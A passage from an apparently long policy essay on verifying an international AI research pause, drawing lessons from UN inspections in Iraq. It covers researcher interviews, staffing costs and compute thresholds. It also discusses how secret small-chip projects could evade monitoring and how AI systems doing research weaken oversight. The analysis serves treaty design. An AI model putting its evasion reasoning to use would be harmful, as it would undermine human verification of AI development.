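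Companies would worry more about trade secrets. A useful algorithm may be simple enough for an inspector to memorize. The proposals rely on confidentiality rules and on automated reviewers that report only violations. Evaluators already have confidentiality rules. METR (2026) sorts what it knows into six levels and limits who sees the most sensitive material. Even so, METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. An international inspectorate that held secrets from every leading AI company would be a much more tempting target.

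The ban would also limit freedom of research, which Scher and colleagues concede is "normally a bad idea." They say they want to ban as little as possible, and work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery and other specific applications would remain legal. But the ban would also cover teaching, publishing and funding prohibited work, and the treaty's technical body could redraw the categories later. Nobody knows whether such a ban would survive in an American court. American law already treats nuclear weapons designs as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of them. A 1979 case over an article on the hydrogen bomb might have tested whether that violates freedom of speech, but the government dropped it.

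It is also hard to predict what research will lead to. A method that makes a medical AI cheaper to train might do the same for every other AI. Scher suggests that high-risk organizations and researchers register their plans before starting. This would protect people from breaking the rules by accident, but it would also give officials a say over work that turns out to be harmless. How much of that work they would delay depends on which research the treaty restricts, and Scher deliberately leaves that open.

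## How far does Iraq's experience apply to AI researchers?

Inspectors checking an AI pause would probably find the experts more easily than the UN did in Iraq, and many of those experts would be in less danger for talking than Iraqi scientists were. But the inspectors would have weaker powers than the UN's had, and often no factory or laboratory to check the experts' answers against. The largest difference is that AI systems now do part of the research, and as that part grows, inspectors can learn less by monitoring people.

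### Who has compared the two?

Little published work seems to compare UN inspections in Iraq with AI verification. The closest is Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), which uses an example from before the 1991 war, when IAEA inspectors concentrated on sites that governments had declared. Baker writes that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite these inspections. This slightly overstates the progress of a program that had not made any weapons-grade material, but the inspections' failure led governments to strengthen nuclear inspections greatly.

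Baker recommends setting up a limited system for AI early, with powers that governments can quickly expand once they have the political will. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. However, Baker applies this lesson to AI chips rather than to people.

Scher suggests that intelligence agencies could look for secret AI projects much as they once looked for secret weapons programs. Scher cites a 2004 review of intelligence on such weapons, which the British government ordered after the search in Iraq found no stockpiles. Scher expects AI research to be harder to detect, because its only inputs with a noticeable physical footprint are chips and data centers, and it needs relatively few chips.

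*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) does not discuss Iraq, but it reaches a similar conclusion from a database of 33 arms control treaties. It calls for continuous monitoring of computing to come first, with site visits as a backup.

### Imposed and agreed inspections

The UN could inspect Iraq because Iraq had lost a war. The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, says the inspections were a condition for ending hostilities, not a negotiated agreement. Nobody could impose such terms on the United States or China, which makes monitoring AI researchers harder. Even in Iraq, with the Security Council's backing, UNMOVIC held only 14 private interviews.

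Treaties sometimes grant strong powers that nobody uses. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and that member has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever demanded one. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, such inspections tend not to happen when the suspect has a powerful ally, because some government has to make the accusation. Under an AI pause, the suspect might itself be one of the two most powerful members.

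Under one proposal, unusual computer use would automatically trigger an inspection. Interviews could work similarly if inspectors drew some names at random, because an invitation would then not amount to an accusation. In Baghdad, the government could tell from each request whom the inspectors were interested in.

An agreement has an advantage over a ceasefire because both sides get something. Under a 1987 missile treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Saddam's government got no such access in return, and it had reason to doubt that honesty would end the sanctions. Two governments that wanted a pause would have a better reason to tell their researchers to cooperate. But the inspectors at the factory checked trucks for missiles, which is less intrusive than asking engineers what they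 have been working on.

The choice of interviewers would matter too. In the database, 95 percent of treaties between two states relied on the states' own inspectors, as the draft AI treaty would. Andersson Sundén and colleagues prefer a new international organization, whose findings would be harder to dismiss as politically motivated. But UNSCOM was also meant to be neutral, and American intelligence used it to eavesdrop on Iraq, so a Chinese researcher would have good reason to ask who paid the interviewer.

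### Finding the people

AI researchers are much easier to find than Iraq's weapons scientists were, at least at first. They sign papers, speak at conferences and appear in the published credits of AI models. Inspectors could compile a long list of them without asking any government. This is an advantage, because UNMOVIC could tell that Iraq's list of scientists was incomplete only by using names it had from other sources.

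However, a list of AI researchers compiled on the first day of a pause would go out of date. Once the research was illegal, newcomers would have to learn it privately and would leave few public traces. Most of Iraq's lists had the same problem, since they ended in 1991 and were little use for finding anyone recruited later. Scher thinks some violators might keep publishing for ideological reasons. Inspectors could find them by reading new papers, as the IAEA already does with nuclear research, but they would not find people in a secret government project that way.

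### What a person risks by talking

An Iraqi scientist who told inspectors too much could expect prison or death, and his relatives might suffer too. A researcher at an American AI company would be more likely to risk being sued or losing a job and valuable shares. That should make interviews easier. This advantage would mostly disappear in countries that jail their critics and in secret government projects anywhere, since people on such projects could go to prison for revealing state secrets.

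If a pause made AI research a crime, researchers would also risk prosecution by admitting they had taken part. This risk mattered less to Iraq's scientists before the war, because they had worked on weapons on the state's orders and mainly feared the state. Inspectors of an AI pause might therefore need to offer immunity to people who came forward, much as Wolfsthal wanted for most of Iraq's experts.

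Scher suggests that world leaders should publicly declare that joining a secret project is a serious offense, even when a superior orders it. The head of the CIA set a precedent in 1973 by directing all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. Iraq's experience shows that staff may not believe such orders.

Some recent evidence suggests that AI researchers will talk to outsiders. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR interviewed roughly 15 Anthropic employees in an 11-week investigation between August and October 2026. That is about as many people as UNMOVIC interviewed privately in Iraq. But Anthropic had agreed to the investigation and could redact the results, so the interviews are weak evidence of what employees would say about work their company was hiding.

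### How many interviewers would it take?

Interviewing 20,000 researchers once a year would take 100 interviewers if each did 200 interviews a year, or about one per working day. That is feasible, since UNMOVIC had 84 inspectors in Iraq in February 2003, and about 100 international officials enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Pay could be a bigger problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the salaries of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, so 100 of them would cost $8 million to $13 million. Senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. If inspectors need that level of expertise to recognize a false answer, 100 of them would cost $50 million to $300 million a year, which two large governments could still afford.

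If three quarters of the researchers refused, roughly the share of UNMOVIC's requests that led to no private interview, the inspectors would hold 5,000 interviews and have 15,000 refusals to look into. Hiring more interviewers would not help, because those researchers would still be unwilling.

The table is also based on the assumptions that inspectors spend two days checking the records of each person who refuses and that 100 of the 20,000 researchers are doing banned work.

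| Who refuses | Interviews held | Refusals | Staff needed | Violators among those who refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20,000 | 0 | 100 | None, but violators can lie |
| All violators and 5 percent of the others | 18,905 | 1,095 | 106 | 1 in 11 |
| Three quarters of everyone, including all violators | 5,000 | 15,000 | 175 | 1 in 150 |

Even the worst case requires only 175 people, but the inspectors lose information because a refusal becomes as poor a clue as it was in Baghdad.

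A treaty could try to make refusals rarer. Baker and colleagues point out that governments could presume that a party which won't cooperate is breaking the rules, as they do in nuclear nonproliferation, or could define non-cooperation as a violation in itself. If that applied to interviews, states would have a strong reason to make their researchers attend, but also a reason to coach them. UNSCOM got plenty of coached testimony from Iraqis who did attend.

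### What research needs besides people

Iraq's weapons experts could do little without equipment, and their work left much more for inspectors to find than AI research does. Inspectors found the biological program partly through air filters, growth media and the layout of a building, and they could use such evidence to test what the scientists told them.

Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), which Scher cites, reports that about half of the new methods in two leading models needed fewer than eight H100 chips. Such work takes around 10^21 operations in total, which eight chips costing roughly $250,000 could perform in about a day and a half at the speed the draft treaty assumes. A small group could therefore do this kind of work without breaking the treaty's limit on unmonitored chips.

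However, researchers can have an idea without knowing whether it works. Scher cites people in the industry who say that many ideas do well in small experiments but disappoint in larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whom Scher also cites, found that the benefit of several of the most important methods depended on the scale of training. A small secret group might therefore have many promising ideas but no way to tell which few were worth using.

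To find out, the group would need a large cluster, and under a pause inspectors would probably be monitoring most large clusters. Scher therefore proposes reviewing the code of training runs on monitored clusters for new methods. The review would miss a state that had a large secret data center as well as a small one. Researchers also disagree about how much compute limits progress today, so it is unclear how much a shortage would slow the research.

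When eight chips in an office are enough for an experiment, the people who ran it may be the best source of information about it, so interviews matter more than they did for Iraq's missiles. But inspectors would have little to check the answers against. UNMOVIC had the same problem with the anthrax that Iraq poured into the ground in 1991. Researchers usually keep records of their experiments, which might help if inspectors had the right to search for them.

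### Fading skills and high salaries

The passage of time helped the inspectors in Iraq, because weapons experts who couldn't practice gradually lost their skills. The Iraq Survey Group reports that Saddam's government moved scientists in and out of universities to slow this loss. AI researchers would not need such help, because work that would remain legal, such as training models for medical diagnosis, uses many of the same techniques as the work that would be banned.

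During a pause in AI development, researchers' knowledge might also stay valuable for longer than it does today. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities currently change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. A researcher who leaves the field therefore soon falls behind. If a pause worked, the field would largely stop advancing, and someone who knew the best methods at the start might still know the best methods five years later. Governments would have to keep monitoring these people for as long as the pause lasted.

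Finding AI researchers other work should be easier than it was for Iraq's weapons scientists, though it could cost far more per person. Paying 5,000 people $500,000 each would cost $2.5 billion a year, while the State Department's program in Baghdad started with $2 million. But most AI researchers would not need a stipend, because their companies could keep selling existing systems and employers in other industries want their skills. Iraq's experts had been dismissed from state jobs, and looters had emptied the country's factories.

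The expensive cases would be the few hundred people a secret project would most want. Some of them could become inspectors, which would also ease the shortage of people able to judge the answers. But an inspector who later joined a company would know its rivals' secrets. The organization that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention makes its inspectors leave after seven years.

Smallwood and Liimatainen warn that delay can be more dangerous with experts than with materials, because materials "do not get impatient or disillusioned". In Iraq, the Americans planned their program after the experts had lost their jobs. Governments negotiating an AI pause would have time to arrange other work for researchers before it began.

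### When AI systems do the research

In Iraq, more weapons research required more skilled people, each of whom was a possible witness. That link between the amount of research and the number of possible witnesses is weakening in AI. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica, METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The speed-up could be from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyze the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models.

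The effect on individual researchers is probably larger than the effect on overall progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates it in three steps:

- Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
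- Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labor, so improving algorithms two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labor.
- Researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, so the labor needed keeps rising. Cotra's final figure is about ten times.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation or see the redacted evidence, calls the result very uncertain. The result is close to the roughly twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff report informally.

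If AI lets researchers work ten times as fast, 20 people can do at least as much as 200 could without it. If each member of a secret project again has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of exposure falls from 87 percent with 200 people to 18 percent with 20. A secret project with few chips would probably get less help from AI than Anthropic does, so the drop would probably be smaller. Inspectors would still have fewer potential witnesses.

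AI is also improving quickly enough that much could change between yearly interviews. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures how long a task would take a skilled human if AI can complete it with a 50% success rate. That length has been doubling about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours for public models. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold in a year.

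Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's projection that Anthropic's AI will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could be doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI.) Todd is extrapolating a recent trend, which may not last. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, and some well-informed forecasters had expected a much smaller speed-up in 2026.

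Scher argues that most AI research today needs both human experts and compute, but will need only compute once AI systems are good enough at it. AI systems are also easy to copy, and the smaller ones run on ordinary computers. Monitoring people might therefore be much less useful in a pause that began in 2028 than in one that began in 2026, because AI systems that are better at research would already exist as files.

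Inspectors could monitor the AI systems instead. Scher's options include scanning what people ask AI to do, letting chips run only approved models, and keeping models that can do AI research from spreading. People would have fewer moral and legal objections to this than to having their laptops searched. But any monitoring of AI use depends on knowing where the chips are, and running a model takes relatively few chips.

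It is also hard to tell when AI has become good enough to matter. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed its early-warning threshold. METR published the review in November, after months of unusually good access. Treaty inspectors might have to make the same judgment about a company or a government that wanted to keep them out.

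Monitoring people would still be somewhat useful, because AI systems do not yet set up secret projects on their own. People have to obtain the chips and a capable model, find a building with enough power, invent a cover story and decide what the AI should work on, and any of them could report the project. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recounts that defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program, even though the treaty it violated had no inspections.

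Defectors exposed the Soviet Union's weapons work, which is a good reason to keep whistleblower channels open. But the Soviet Union had already developed the weapons by then, so whistleblowers may not give an early warning. People who help with only one part of a project may also not know what it is for. For example, an electrician who wires a data center has no reason to think the project is illegal.

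If AI did most of the research, inspectors would learn more from the people who buy chips and run or guard data centers than from scientists. A register that covered only AI researchers would leave these people out, as Iraq left drivers and guards off its list of weapons experts.
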